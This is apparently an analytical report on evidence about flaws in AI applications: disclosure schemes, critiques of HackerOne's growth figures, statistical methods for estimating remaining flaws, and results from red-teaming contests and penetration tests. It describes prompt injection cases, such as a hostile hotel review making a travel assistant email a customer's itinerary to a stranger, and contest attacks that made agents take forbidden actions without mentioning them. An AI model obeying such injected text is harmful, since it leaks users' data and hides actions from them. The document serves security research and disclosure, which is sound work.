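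The panel is the most valuable part of the proposal. It could examine confidential test data that the company would never show a hunter, and decide whether a few bad outputs reflected a real flaw or an unrepresentative sample. The company is often the only party with the data to settle such a dispute, and it has an interest in the result.

The weak point is that the company writes the description. If the booking company states that its assistant never shares an itinerary without the customer's approval, the hotel review attack clearly violates that description. But Cattell and colleagues would let companies exclude known problems that they can't or don't intend to fix within a year, so the booking company could exclude prompt injection. They also propose adding popular uses that a company left out, but this wouldn't restore a weakness that the company had deliberately excluded.

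The OLMo event at DEF CON tested this framework. McGregor and colleagues expected the jailbreaks that participants found to help improve the next versions of OLMo and its filter. They recommend recording flaws in a public database, partly because examples of accepted reports would show newcomers what to submit.

Longpre and colleagues have concentrated on getting reports to everyone who needs them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports on to all affected companies. Their later reporting tool, FLARE-AI (2026), has one form with six required fields. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the hunter chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where companies could subscribe to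 reports by topic. Meta, for example, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

There is a good case against publishing early. McGregor and colleagues point out that disclosure warns users and companies that build on a model, but also gives attackers a guide to flaws that developers haven't adequately repaired. The risk is greater when nobody can be sure that a repair is complete. Brave published its account of Comet after a retest appeared to show that the flaw was fixed, but a form of the attack still worked. A jailbreak can also affect several companies' models, so publishing after the first company repairs its model may expose the others' users.

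Complete secrecy also has drawbacks, because the other companies may not know they have the flaw. A sensible compromise would be to send the full evidence privately to every affected company and publish a short record without the attack text. The record could have the same six fields as the hotel review record, plus the type of repair. That would be enough for most outside research and would give an attacker little help.

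Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by delivering reports without storing them centrally, so outsiders will learn from it only if the recipients publish what they receive.

Adoption of FLARE-AI is at an early stage. Its development partners include MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several partners have committed to connecting their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

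### Legal risk and unreported flaws

Some people who find flaws never report them because they fear legal trouble. Many programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against hunters who test in good faith and follow the rules. In the United States, exemptions from copyright law also give researchers limited permission to study protected systems.

A safe harbour that depends on a programme's rules may not protect someone who tests for flaws the programme excludes, which at many companies would include jailbreaks. The booking company's promise also doesn't bind the supplier of its model or the customer's email provider. A hunter therefore has a reason to avoid attacks that cross from one company's system into another's, such as the hotel review attack. McGregor and colleagues want policies that protect independent testing even where a company has no reporting programme.

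Anonymous reporting would reduce the risk, but only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow it. HackerOne doesn't offer retests for anonymous reports, so a hunter who reports anonymously may also lose the chance to check the fix.

If an application generates sexual images of children, a hunter who saves one as proof may be committing a crime, regardless of intent. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this. FLARE-AI has a question about such material at the start and directs hunters who have found it to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. These failures could therefore be largely absent from bounty records even if they are common.

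## What report counts measure

In October 2025 HackerOne announced that valid reports of AI flaws on its platform had risen 210% in a year. Its next annual report gave a rise of 222%, but over two years. If HackerOne used the same definition and starting year both times, then for every 100 valid reports in the first year there were 310 in the second and 322 in the third, an increase of only about 4% in the latest year.

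The number of reports depends on how many people searched, where they looked and what the programmes accepted, as well as on how many flaws there were to find. Report counts alone therefore don't show that language model applications were getting worse before 2025, or that they stopped getting worse that year.

### HackerOne's growth figures

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counts 1,121 programmes "with AI in scope or with a valid AI report", up 270% in a year. AI reports grew by 210%, so the average number per programme fell by about 16% (3.10 ÷ 3.70 = 0.84).

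This fall is weak evidence of safer products, because the definition also counts programmes that don't mention AI once they accept a single AI report. Adding these programmes pulls the average down. Suppose 100 programmes cover AI and receive 10 reports each. The next year they receive 20 each, and 200 other programmes accept one each. The average falls from 10 to 7.3, although no programme received fewer reports.

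In its press release, HackerOne (2025) left out the second half of the definition and wrote that 1,121 programmes "included AI in scope". This wording probably overstates how many companies had asked for such reports.

A year later, HackerOne's chief executive Kara Sprague told Zorz that the number of programmes with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years. That doesn't fit a 270% rise in the first of those years. The 270% rise implies a starting point of about 303 programmes, which would double to 606, so more than 500 programmes would have had to drop AI from their scope in the second year. More likely, the newer figure leaves out programmes that had only received an AI report.

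The year before, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024) had counted AI assets, the individual products or models that programmes list as in scope, and reported a 171% rise. A HackerOne press release applied the same figure to "security programs adding AI assets into scope", but one programme can list many assets, so a 171% rise in assets does not mean an equal rise in programmes.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
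|---|---|---|---|
| Platform data from | June 2023 to June 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Valid AI reports | – | Up 210% in one year | Up 222% in two years |
| Measure of AI coverage | AI assets in scope, up 171% in one year | Programmes with AI in scope or a valid AI report, up 270% in one year | Programmes with AI assets in scope, doubled in two years |
| Valid reports of all kinds | About 79,000 (implied by the next year's growth) | 84,900 | 92,194 |

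The periods match closely enough for the 4% estimate, but the definition of an AI report may also have changed. Valid reports of all kinds rose by about 9% between the last two editions, so if the 4% estimate is right, AI reports became a slightly smaller share of the total.

The yearly totals also conflict with Sprague's statement to McKinsey that reports had risen 76% in a year while the valid share held steady. Sprague may have compared a short recent period with the same period a year earlier. Based on the yearly totals, the average payment per valid report barely changed, from $954 to $966. These totals are better evidence than the 76% figure, which implied that the average payment fell by more than a quarter.

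Growth by category is even harder to interpret. In the 2025 edition, reports of prompt injection rose 540% and reports of disclosed sensitive information rose 152%. In the 2026 edition, HackerOne highlights two-year growth in three other categories: system prompt leakage (up 557%), misinformation (up 455%) and improper output handling (up 264%).

None of those three names is among the ten categories HackerOne charted in 2025. "Improper output handling" is close to the older "insecure output handling", but system prompt leakage has no obvious counterpart. HackerOne may have re-sorted the older reports under the new names. If it didn't, some of the 557% comes from having a new label to choose.

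Prompt injection is oddly missing from the new list. If reports of it had held steady in the second year, they would still be up 540% over two years, more than reports of misinformation. Perhaps they fell, or staff now file some of them under system prompt leakage, or HackerOne chose to highlight other categories.

HackerOne's 2025 edition describes this kind of relabelling in ordinary software. Reports of "improper authorization" fell 9%, while reports in two related categories rose 18% and 29%. HackerOne attributes the fall to more precise classification and says the underlying risk is still rising.

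HackerOne also publishes its headline percentages without the number of AI reports they are based on. A rise of 557% could mean that 7 reports became 46 or that 700 became about 4,600. In the first case, one hunter with a productive month could account for most of the growth.

The AI total also combines very different failures. In the 2024 edition, 55% of AI reports concerned what HackerOne calls AI safety, such as offensive or dangerous content. These reports earned $401 on average, compared with $689 in AI security programmes. The next year, security flaws made up 65% of the increase in AI reports. If there were 100 reports at first, 55 of them about safety, the 210 added the next year would include about 136 about security and 74 about safety. Security reports would have roughly quadrupled, while safety reports would have slightly more than doubled. This calculation is rough because the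 55% may include rejected submissions.

HackerOne has a commercial interest in these numbers. Its summary of the 2026 edition follows the 222% with a link to its AI testing service. Bozdemir (2025), in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, uses the 210% to argue for automated triage, which HackerOne sells. This doesn't make the percentages false, but customers need the counts to judge whether AI flaws are a large problem. HackerOne could clear up most of the confusion by publishing the counts each year with a fixed definition.

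### From flaws to published reports

The number of flaws that outsiders can count, $R$, is a product of several quantities:

$$R = N \times s \times f \times c \times u \times a \times p$$

$N$ is the number of distinct flaws in the application. Each of the other terms is the share of the remaining flaws that gets through one more step:

- $s$: somebody looks in the right place
- $f$: that person finds the flaw
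- $c$: the flaw is in scope
- $u$: the hunter submits it
- $a$: triage accepts it
- $p$: the company or the hunter publishes it

Suppose two vendors sell travel assistants, and one product has a quarter as many flaws as the other.

| | Safer vendor | Less safe vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 100 | 400 |
| Sought | 80 (80%) | 160 (40%) |
| Found | 40 (50%) | 40 (25%) |
| In scope | 30 (75%) | 20 (50%) |
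| Submitted | 24 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| Accepted | 18 (75%) | 8 (80%) |
| Published | 9 (50%) | 2 (25%) |

The safer vendor has more than four times as many published flaws as the other because it pays well, accepts more kinds of report and lets bounty hunters publish their findings. If both vendors fix everything they accept, the safer one will have 82 flaws left and the other 392, so a customer who chose the assistant with fewer published flaws would get the less safe one.

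We could estimate $N$ from $R$ if we had estimates of the six shares, but the errors in those estimates multiply. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the estimate of $N$ could be wrong by a factor of $1.5^6$, or about 11, in either direction.

Among the hunters HackerOne surveyed, the share working on AI rose from 9% to 19% between the 2024 and 2025 editions. If the total number of hunters stayed the same and each AI hunter remained as productive as before, this would multiply AI reports by 2.1. The reported growth was a factor of 3.1, so wider scope, higher rewards, better tools and any increase in the number of flaws would together account for a factor of only about 1.5.

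HackerOne's total payments for valid reports of AI flaws rose 339% over the same period, so the average payment per report rose by about 42%. The 2025 edition also finds that, across 68 cases in which programmes cut rewards by at least 20%, valid reports fell by an average of 22% in the following 12 weeks.

Report counts also vary with how recently a programme updated its scope. On HackerOne, programmes that did so in the last six months receive over four times as many submissions as those that last did so more than 18 months ago. The updates may not cause all of this difference, because companies that keep their scope current probably also answer hunters faster and release more new features.

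In a survey for *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), half of the hackers had left at least one bug they found unreported. Reasons included an unresponsive company (27%), the lack of any reporting channel (27%) and the lack of a bounty (19%). The survey doesn't give $u$, the share of bugs that went unreported, because a hacker who withheld one bug out of a hundred counts the same as one who withheld ninety.

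Recent experience with ordinary software shows how much a change in search can affect report counts. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures of flaws with CVE numbers doubled in 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for software flaws, has verified at least 129,000 of them. Programmers are unlikely to have started making twice as many mistakes within a year. Many of these flaws were probably in the code already, and better tools made them easier to find.

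Hours are becoming a poorer measure of search effort as more bounty hunters use AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a bounty for flaws in software for WordPress, a system for building websites. The share of reports whose finders said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the spring. A hunter may have covered far more code in an hour in April than in November, so even a programme that recorded hours could misjudge how thoroughly people had searched.

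### Search effort in older research

Security researchers debated how to interpret counts of flaws long before language models. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) asked whether finding and fixing flaws depletes the supply. Records of flaws in widely used software showed little evidence that discoveries became rarer over time. This may be because the supply was so large that repairs barely reduced it.

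In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) found a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. Reports of flaws in its oldest code became rarer over seven and a half years, though that code still accounted for 62% of the flaws reported in the period.

OpenBSD kept much of its code for years, so people could gradually remove the flaws in it. The company behind the travel assistant may replace its model every few months, and an attack that failed on the old model may work on the new one. Repairs to the orchestration code are more like repairs to OpenBSD, since they last until somebody changes that code. If flaws in these applications do become scarcer, I expect that to happen first in the orchestration code.

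Neither study had a direct measure of how hard people had searched, so a fall in reports might mean that few flaws were left or that hunters had lost interest.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, provide evidence that hunters do move on. They studied rewards from 35 public HackerOne programmes between December 2013 and February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of valid reports within weeks of launch, after which the weekly number fell roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch. At this rate, a programme gets about a third as many reports in its 16th week as in its first.

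If the curve held for two full years, the second year would bring

$$2^{0.6} - 1 \approx 52\%$$

as many reports as the first. A company that launched a bounty for its travel assistant could therefore expect its reports to fall by nearly half in the second year without making the product any safer. This might also help explain HackerOne's 4%, if many programmes added AI during the first year of growth. The 35 programmes were for ordinary software, however, and some did not follow the pattern. Twitter's reports arrived at an almost constant rate.

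Part of the decline comes from competition. In the simplest of four regressions, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at an existing programme. Individual hunters also ran out of ideas, and within one programme their chance of finding another bug fell much faster than the rewards rose. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each hunter finds the bugs their particular skills can uncover and then does better to look elsewhere.

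A programme therefore needs new hunters more than longer hours from the same ones. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs grew in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many bugs. I think this relationship is less informative than it looks. The data recorded rewards, so the count of hunters probably includes only people who had found a bug, and each additional hunter then adds at least one. Maillart and colleagues also had no data on how long anyone had searched.

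An auction would give some indication of the effort needed to find a flaw. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment in which the reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a flaw. Only the first reporter gets paid, so a hunter who waits for a higher price risks getting nothing. If nobody reports a way to steal itineraries at $1,000 but somebody does at $20,000, the price is some evidence of how hard the flaw was to find. However, a flaw might also go unreported at $1,000 because few hunters know about the auction. Maillart and colleagues add that it is difficult to choose the starting reward and its rate of increase when nobody knows how much work is involved.

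### When nobody finds anything

A search without a find can put a limit on how often an attack works. The formula used earlier for retesting a repair gives the highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with $n$ independent attempts that all fail. Unless $n$ is small, that rate is close to

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

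Even a low limit can allow many failures in a popular product. If the travel assistant reads a hostile review in a million conversations and the attack succeeds in 0.1% of them, a thousand itineraries would be stolen. Maillart and colleagues cite the same problem from early work on software reliability, where showing that a routine fails less than once in a billion runs took about a billion tests.

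The rule also works with hours in place of attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the roughly 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first private bounty, which implies a rate of at most about one per 1,600 hours for hunters of that kind under those conditions.

The limit is misleading when some wordings of an attack work much more often than others. Suppose there are a thousand ways to word a hostile review, and exactly one of them always works. Staff who try 300 wordings at random will miss it about 74% of the time. They will then correctly report that the average success rate is probably below 1%. But an attacker who finds the working version can use it every time, so the average doesn't measure the risk to that attacker's victims.

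Updates reduce the number of attempts that still count. If staff test 30 times a week for ten weeks and the company changes the model every week, only the last 30 attempts apply to the current product. The limit then rises from 1% to about 10%.

Rewordings have a similar effect. A hunter may write 300 prompts by expressing each of ten ideas in 30 ways. If all versions of an idea tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to ten attempts than to 300, and the limit rises to about 26%. More automated rewordings would look more impressive but add little evidence. No finite number of attempts covers every possible rewording, and an attacker may use an idea that none of the 300 prompts included.

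### When new patterns keep appearing

Suppose a company has sorted 200 bug bounty reports by failure pattern and wants to know how likely the next report is to reveal a new pattern. A biologist who has caught 200 insects faces the same question about new species.

Böhme, in *STADS* (2018), treats software testing as this kind of sampling. The main tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It divides the number of patterns seen exactly once by the number of reports. If 24 patterns appear once each among the 200 reports, the estimate is

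$$\frac{24}{200} = 12\%$$

This works because 24 of the 200 reports have a pattern that appears in no other report, so a report picked at random has a 12% chance of being new relative to the rest. The next report should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same kind of search.

The method can also put an upper limit on the chance of an error when a search has found none. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the chance that the next test exposes an error can be no higher than the estimated chance that it finds anything new. For the travel assistant, if no report has involved stolen money, the chance that the next one does is at most about 12%. The 3/n rule gives a tighter limit of 1.5% for that specific failure. Good–Turing is more useful for failures that nobody named in advance.

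Böhme's main application is fuzzing, in which a program automatically generates huge numbers of inputs and records what each one does, even when it reveals nothing new. Bounty programmes have much less suitable data, because hunters choose where to look and usually earn nothing for a flaw that someone else has already reported.

Published lists are especially unsuitable because most leave out duplicates. If a company lists each flaw once, every pattern could appear only once, and the estimate would be 100%. The company could include the duplicates, but hunters who recognise a known flaw may still not bother to submit it, which would make new patterns seem more common than they are.

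The estimate also depends on what counts as one pattern. The ten invented reports about the travel assistant, sorted earlier by route, effect and missing control, produce four different results.

| How the ten reports are sorted | Patterns seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| By effect | 0 | 0% |
| By missing control | 1 | 10% |
| By entry route | 3 | 30% |
| By all three together | 8 | 80% |

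A sample of ten is far too small for real use, but even with a larger one, the estimate would depend on how the reports are grouped. If each wording of a jailbreak counts as its own pattern, nearly every report will seem new, however many arrive. Grouping jailbreaks by method can produce a useful estimate, as long as the staff grouping them agree on where one method ends and another begins.

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require all patterns to be equally common, but it describes the next report rather than what the most skilled attacker could find. If only one hunter in a thousand has the skills to find a certain kind of flaw, that kind will hardly affect the 12% estimate, although a criminal group with those skills might find several examples in a week.

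A new feature can quickly make the estimate obsolete. If the booking company lets its assistant make payments, hunters will test the payments, and many of their first reports will show patterns that could not have appeared among the 200.

### When two teams find the same flaws

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from two samples. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

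Suppose two teams test the travel assistant separately. One finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, and 12 of the flaws are on both lists. The first team had already found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws in the product, its own 40 flaws imply a total of

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Chance alone makes the estimated total of about 100 uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 65 to 130.

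The calculation works only if the teams search independently and all flaws are about equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones. If the assistant really has 300 flaws, 50 easy and 250 hard, the first team might find 30 easy and 10 hard flaws, and the second 20 easy and 10 hard ones. If the teams otherwise search independently, the expected overlap is 12 easy flaws and 0.4 hard ones. The lists would look like those in the example, so the estimate would still be about 100, a third of the true number.

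Shared tools make this worse. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, plausibly argues that hunters who all use the same leading models will have the same blind spots. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, links duplicate reports at curl to several people running the same tools. If two teams using the same tool both found the same 24 flaws instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 50. They would have found 46 between them, so the company might conclude that only four were left.

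HackerOne's data on automated hunters show how narrow such a search can be. According to Williams, these programs submitted more than 1,100 reports during the period covered by the 2025 edition, and nearly half were valid. Of the valid reports, 78% concerned cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser. The findings of two such programs would probably overlap heavily and reveal very little about a company's other flaws.

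Teams can also overlap too little. If one tests the assistant's email features and the other tests its handling of images, they might share only three flaws, and the estimate would rise to 400. A bounty encourages this separation, because a hunter who expects duplicates in one area has a reason to try another.

Repairs between the two searches cause a similar error. Suppose the company fixes half of the first team's 40 flaws, including six of the 12 that the second team would also have found. The second team now finds 24 flaws, six of them already on the first list, and the formula gives 160 instead of 100. If there were really 100 flaws at the start, only 80 remain, so the estimate has risen to twice the true number even though the repairs made the product safer.

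Jailbreaks are a more basic problem, because there may be no definite number of them to estimate. Two teams could find the same weakness in a model and report it using different prompts. If the company compares the exact text, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. It could compare methods instead, but the list of methods grows whenever somebody invents one. The calculation makes more sense for missing permission checks, because the application has a limited number of tools and staff can list what each one may do.

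A company that wants to use this method should give both teams the same version, leave it unchanged until both have finished, and keep their findings separate. The exception is a flaw that is already putting customers at risk, which can be repaired sooner. The company should also estimate the number of easy and hard flaws separately. The estimates still leave out flaws that neither team had the skills to find, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

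### When any count can be good news

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. If a company removes a guardrail and nothing bad happens, the guardrail's supporters can still argue that the company was lucky. Herley concludes that almost no evidence can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary.

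Report counts have the same problem, because people can interpret a rise or fall however they like. HackerOne's 2025 edition treats a 9% fall in reports of improper authentication (weak checks on who a user is) as a sign of progress. Yet it treats a fall in reports after a programme cuts its rewards as a sign that hunters have lost interest and that the company knows less about its weaknesses. Both explanations could be right, but the second would also fit the authentication figures, because total rewards for those flaws fell 22% in the same year, which reduced the average payment per report by about 14%.

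A rise in reports can also be interpreted in different ways. Bozdemir writes that the 210% rise in AI reports "signals progress", because companies are finding more flaws, and also that it exposes a growing problem with repairs. Whatever happened to its customers, a company could describe more reports as proof that its bounty works and fewer reports as proof that its product is safe.

A company can avoid this problem by stating, before a search begins, a claim that the search could refute. The booking company might state that ten experienced hunters, each with 40 hours and the best public AI tools, will not get the assistant to email an itinerary to a stranger. One success would refute the claim. If all ten fail, the company has learned something about attackers with similar skills and tools, provided it also publishes how many of them used their 40 hours. The claim should name the version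 of the assistant, because an update to the model or the mail tool would require a new test.

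## How bounty reports compare with other evidence

Bounty hunters choose their own targets and normally report only the attacks that worked. A recurring failure pattern in their reports could therefore reflect their habits more than the products. It is stronger evidence about the products if it also appears in data gathered in other ways, such as contests that log every attempt, tests that companies commission on their own products, advisories for open-source code, and traces of real attacks.

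### Open attack competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prize money by attacking AI models. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers wrote the 44 scenarios, which included getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The tools and data were simulated.

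Participants got every model to fail at every behaviour they tested, though Claude models were the most resistant. The paper's overall attack success rate of 12.7% is the share of user sessions in which an attack succeeded. A session could contain several attempts, and about 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. These results support the pattern in reports about Copilot, Gemini and Cursor, where text from outsiders ended up controlling tools. The comparison wasn't controlled, since participants could choose which method to try in each scenario.

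A second competition, in late 2025, tested only indirect injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bounty reports can't support a comparison between models like the one from Gray Swan's contest. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order to keep participants from favouring particular models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the contest, co-wrote the paper on it, but so did staff of two government institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*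 says such comparisons can help users judge the risks of different models.

The size of the differences depends on how success is defined. To succeed in the contest, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1% to 3%, so the success rates of attacks on both models would have been about twice as high or more if the contest had counted actions alone. In the hotel review case, the stranger gets the itinerary whether or not the assistant mentions the email, though a mention would warn the customer.

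Successes kept rising in step with attempts, but the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted slightly reworded attacks as new, so the rise may not reflect an endless supply of flaws. Of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept for later testing, 63 were near-copies of one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, makes the same point about tests by companies, and reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

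Attacks also carried over between models, mostly in one direction. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A bounty report about a well-defended model may therefore also apply to many of its competitors.

Smaller contests show how much success rates depend on the task. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which 839 people submitted 208,095 different attacks on a simulated email assistant. The test resembled EchoLeak because an attack had to get through the whole chain from the incoming email to the tool call. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box, in which 98% of active players solved the easiest task and 34% solved the hardest. Active players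 were those who had solved at least one task, so the 98% leaves out everyone who tried and solved nothing. Of the 504 people who registered, 42% solved the easiest task.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 challenge on indirect injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors and reports that new scenarios were due each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the challenge a bug bounty on "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds the model in real products. That would bring it closer to live applications than the earlier contests, although the attacks still run in sandboxes.

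Kahn's article came out the day the contest launched and has no results. In it, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that in 2024 skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day, and that models have become much more robust since. He also says that fewer people now have the skills to attack them. A lower success rate in the new contest could therefore come from better models or from weaker attackers.

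### Why a success rate is not a rate of harm

Every attempt in these contests is an attack, but very few ordinary conversations contain one. The number of victims depends heavily on how often hostile text reaches the application, which a contest doesn't measure. For example, if one in 100,000 conversations with the travel assistant includes a hostile review and 3.2% of those attacks succeed, a million conversations lead to about 0.3 stolen itineraries.

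The same model could also fail much more often. The 3.2% includes all the participants' failed drafts, but a real attacker would reuse wording that had already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. At a 50% success rate, a million conversations would lead to five stolen itineraries, about 16 times as many as at 3.2%.

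Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call they needed, which real attackers seldom do. This is a good argument about a stranger's first attempt, but not about an attack that already works.

### Commissioned tests of live products

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. The company chooses the target and normally pays the testers whether or not they find anything, so their results depend less than bounty reports do on which flaws earn rewards.

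CyberCX (2026), a security company in Australia and New Zealand, reports on more than 7,500 assessments for over 1,400 customers in three years. Half of its penetration tests of AI applications had at least one severe finding, almost double the rate for web applications. CyberCX thinks this is probably because companies are adopting AI faster than they can put the usual security controls in place.

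AI applications had severe findings more often than web applications but less often than internal networks, which many of them run on, so comparing them only with websites makes them look unusually bad. A published synthesis of the full report, *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), defines "severe" as high or critical and reports a severe finding in 26% of web application tests and 71% of internal network tests.

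CyberCX's announcement doesn't give the number of AI tests. The range of uncertainty from chance alone would be about 35% to 65% if there were 40 tests, and 45% to 55% if there were 400.

Shadow AI Watch lists seven kinds of flaw that CyberCX's testers kept finding. In one, the application relied on the model to track who the user was and what they could access, and testers could overwrite this information with a prompt. If the travel assistant worked this way, a customer could claim to be someone else, and the orchestration code would fetch that person's bookings without checking. The other six are prompt injection, weak guardrails, exposed system prompts, insecure connections to tools, missing content filters and biased output.

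Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, has published similar figures from tests at more than 2,700 organisations (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*). In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), 32% of findings in AI and language model systems were high-risk, compared with about 12% in conventional software. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the language model findings, and excessive agency 4%. Some of the gap between those two shares may come from labelling, since a flaw like the hotel review attack fits both categories.

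Cobalt's 32% is the share of findings that were severe, and CyberCX's 50% is the share of tests with at least one severe finding, so the two figures are compatible. If each finding independently had a 32% chance of being severe, a test with two findings would have a 54% chance of including a severe one, and a test with ten would have a 98% chance.

Customers had resolved 38.4% of the AI findings, compared with 77.3% of those in programming interfaces. Cobalt describes this as two unresolved flaws for each resolved one, but 38.4% works out to 1.6. The median repair time for high-risk AI flaws rose from 19 days to 36 in a year. Cobalt explains that customers have started on the harder repairs, which is plausible because the share they resolved also rose, by 17 percentage points. Both companies profit from demand for tests, and neither company's account includes the hours its testers spent on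 AI systems.

### Fifty advisories for open-source software

Maintainers of open-source projects publish advisories to tell users about flaws in their code. For *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu collected the advisories published on GitHub up to June 2025 for 89 popular language model applications and three inference frameworks, which are programs that run a model on a user's own hardware. They found 50 advisories, 21 for applications and 29 for frameworks. Only ten of the applications had any. The other 79 may have had few flaws, few people looking for them, or maintainers who fixed flaws without announcing them.

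The applications mostly had flaws familiar from other web software. Six advisories concerned server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Five concerned cross-site scripting, and five concerned missing or weak access checks. In the frameworks, the most common problems were crashes and overloads (ten) and flaws that let an attacker run code (seven). Some frameworks loaded model files without checking that they were safe, so an attacker could use a malicious file to take over the computer.

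Maintainers rated 12 of the application advisories and 14 of the framework advisories high or critical. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classed only three of the 50 advisories as specific to language models, meaning the flaw affected the model's work or exposed data connected with it. One exposed users' chats and two leaked credentials. Missing access checks caused all three, and none was a prompt injection.

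The lack of injections probably reflects what advisories cover more than what goes wrong in the applications. An advisory normally identifies the version of the code that users should replace, and a maintainer may consider an injected instruction a problem with the model. Still, request forgery, one of the patterns, closely matches the Copilot attacks through Microsoft's image services. In both, a trusted server fetched an address that came from an attacker.

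Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found an average time to repair of 234 days for applications (median 41) and 504 days for frameworks (median about 399). These figures aren't directly comparable with HackerOne's average of 62 days, because they count from the release of the flawed version, not from when somebody reported the flaw. If an advisory didn't name the first affected version, the researchers assumed that the flaw had been there since the project began. The figures therefore estimate how long users ran flawed code, often before anyone knew about the flaw.

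The study counted four flaws that remained unrepaired, all rated high or critical. The maintainers of the framework vLLM had declined to fix a flaw because it affected only an uncommon setup. The total is uncertain because the paper describes a credential leak in the application AnythingLLM as unrepaired in one place and repaired in another.

### Are real attackers using these routes?

Google searched archived public web pages for known patterns of injected instructions, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive covers two to three billion pages a month. Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine manipulation and some malicious instructions, including commands to delete a user's files. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks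 Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google as saying it "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks". Google concluded that attackers were not yet using researchers' 2025 methods at scale.

Google's search is good evidence about public web pages in early 2026, but it could not have found attacks that arrive through private channels such as email, as EchoLeak did. It would also have missed any wording that didn't match a known pattern.

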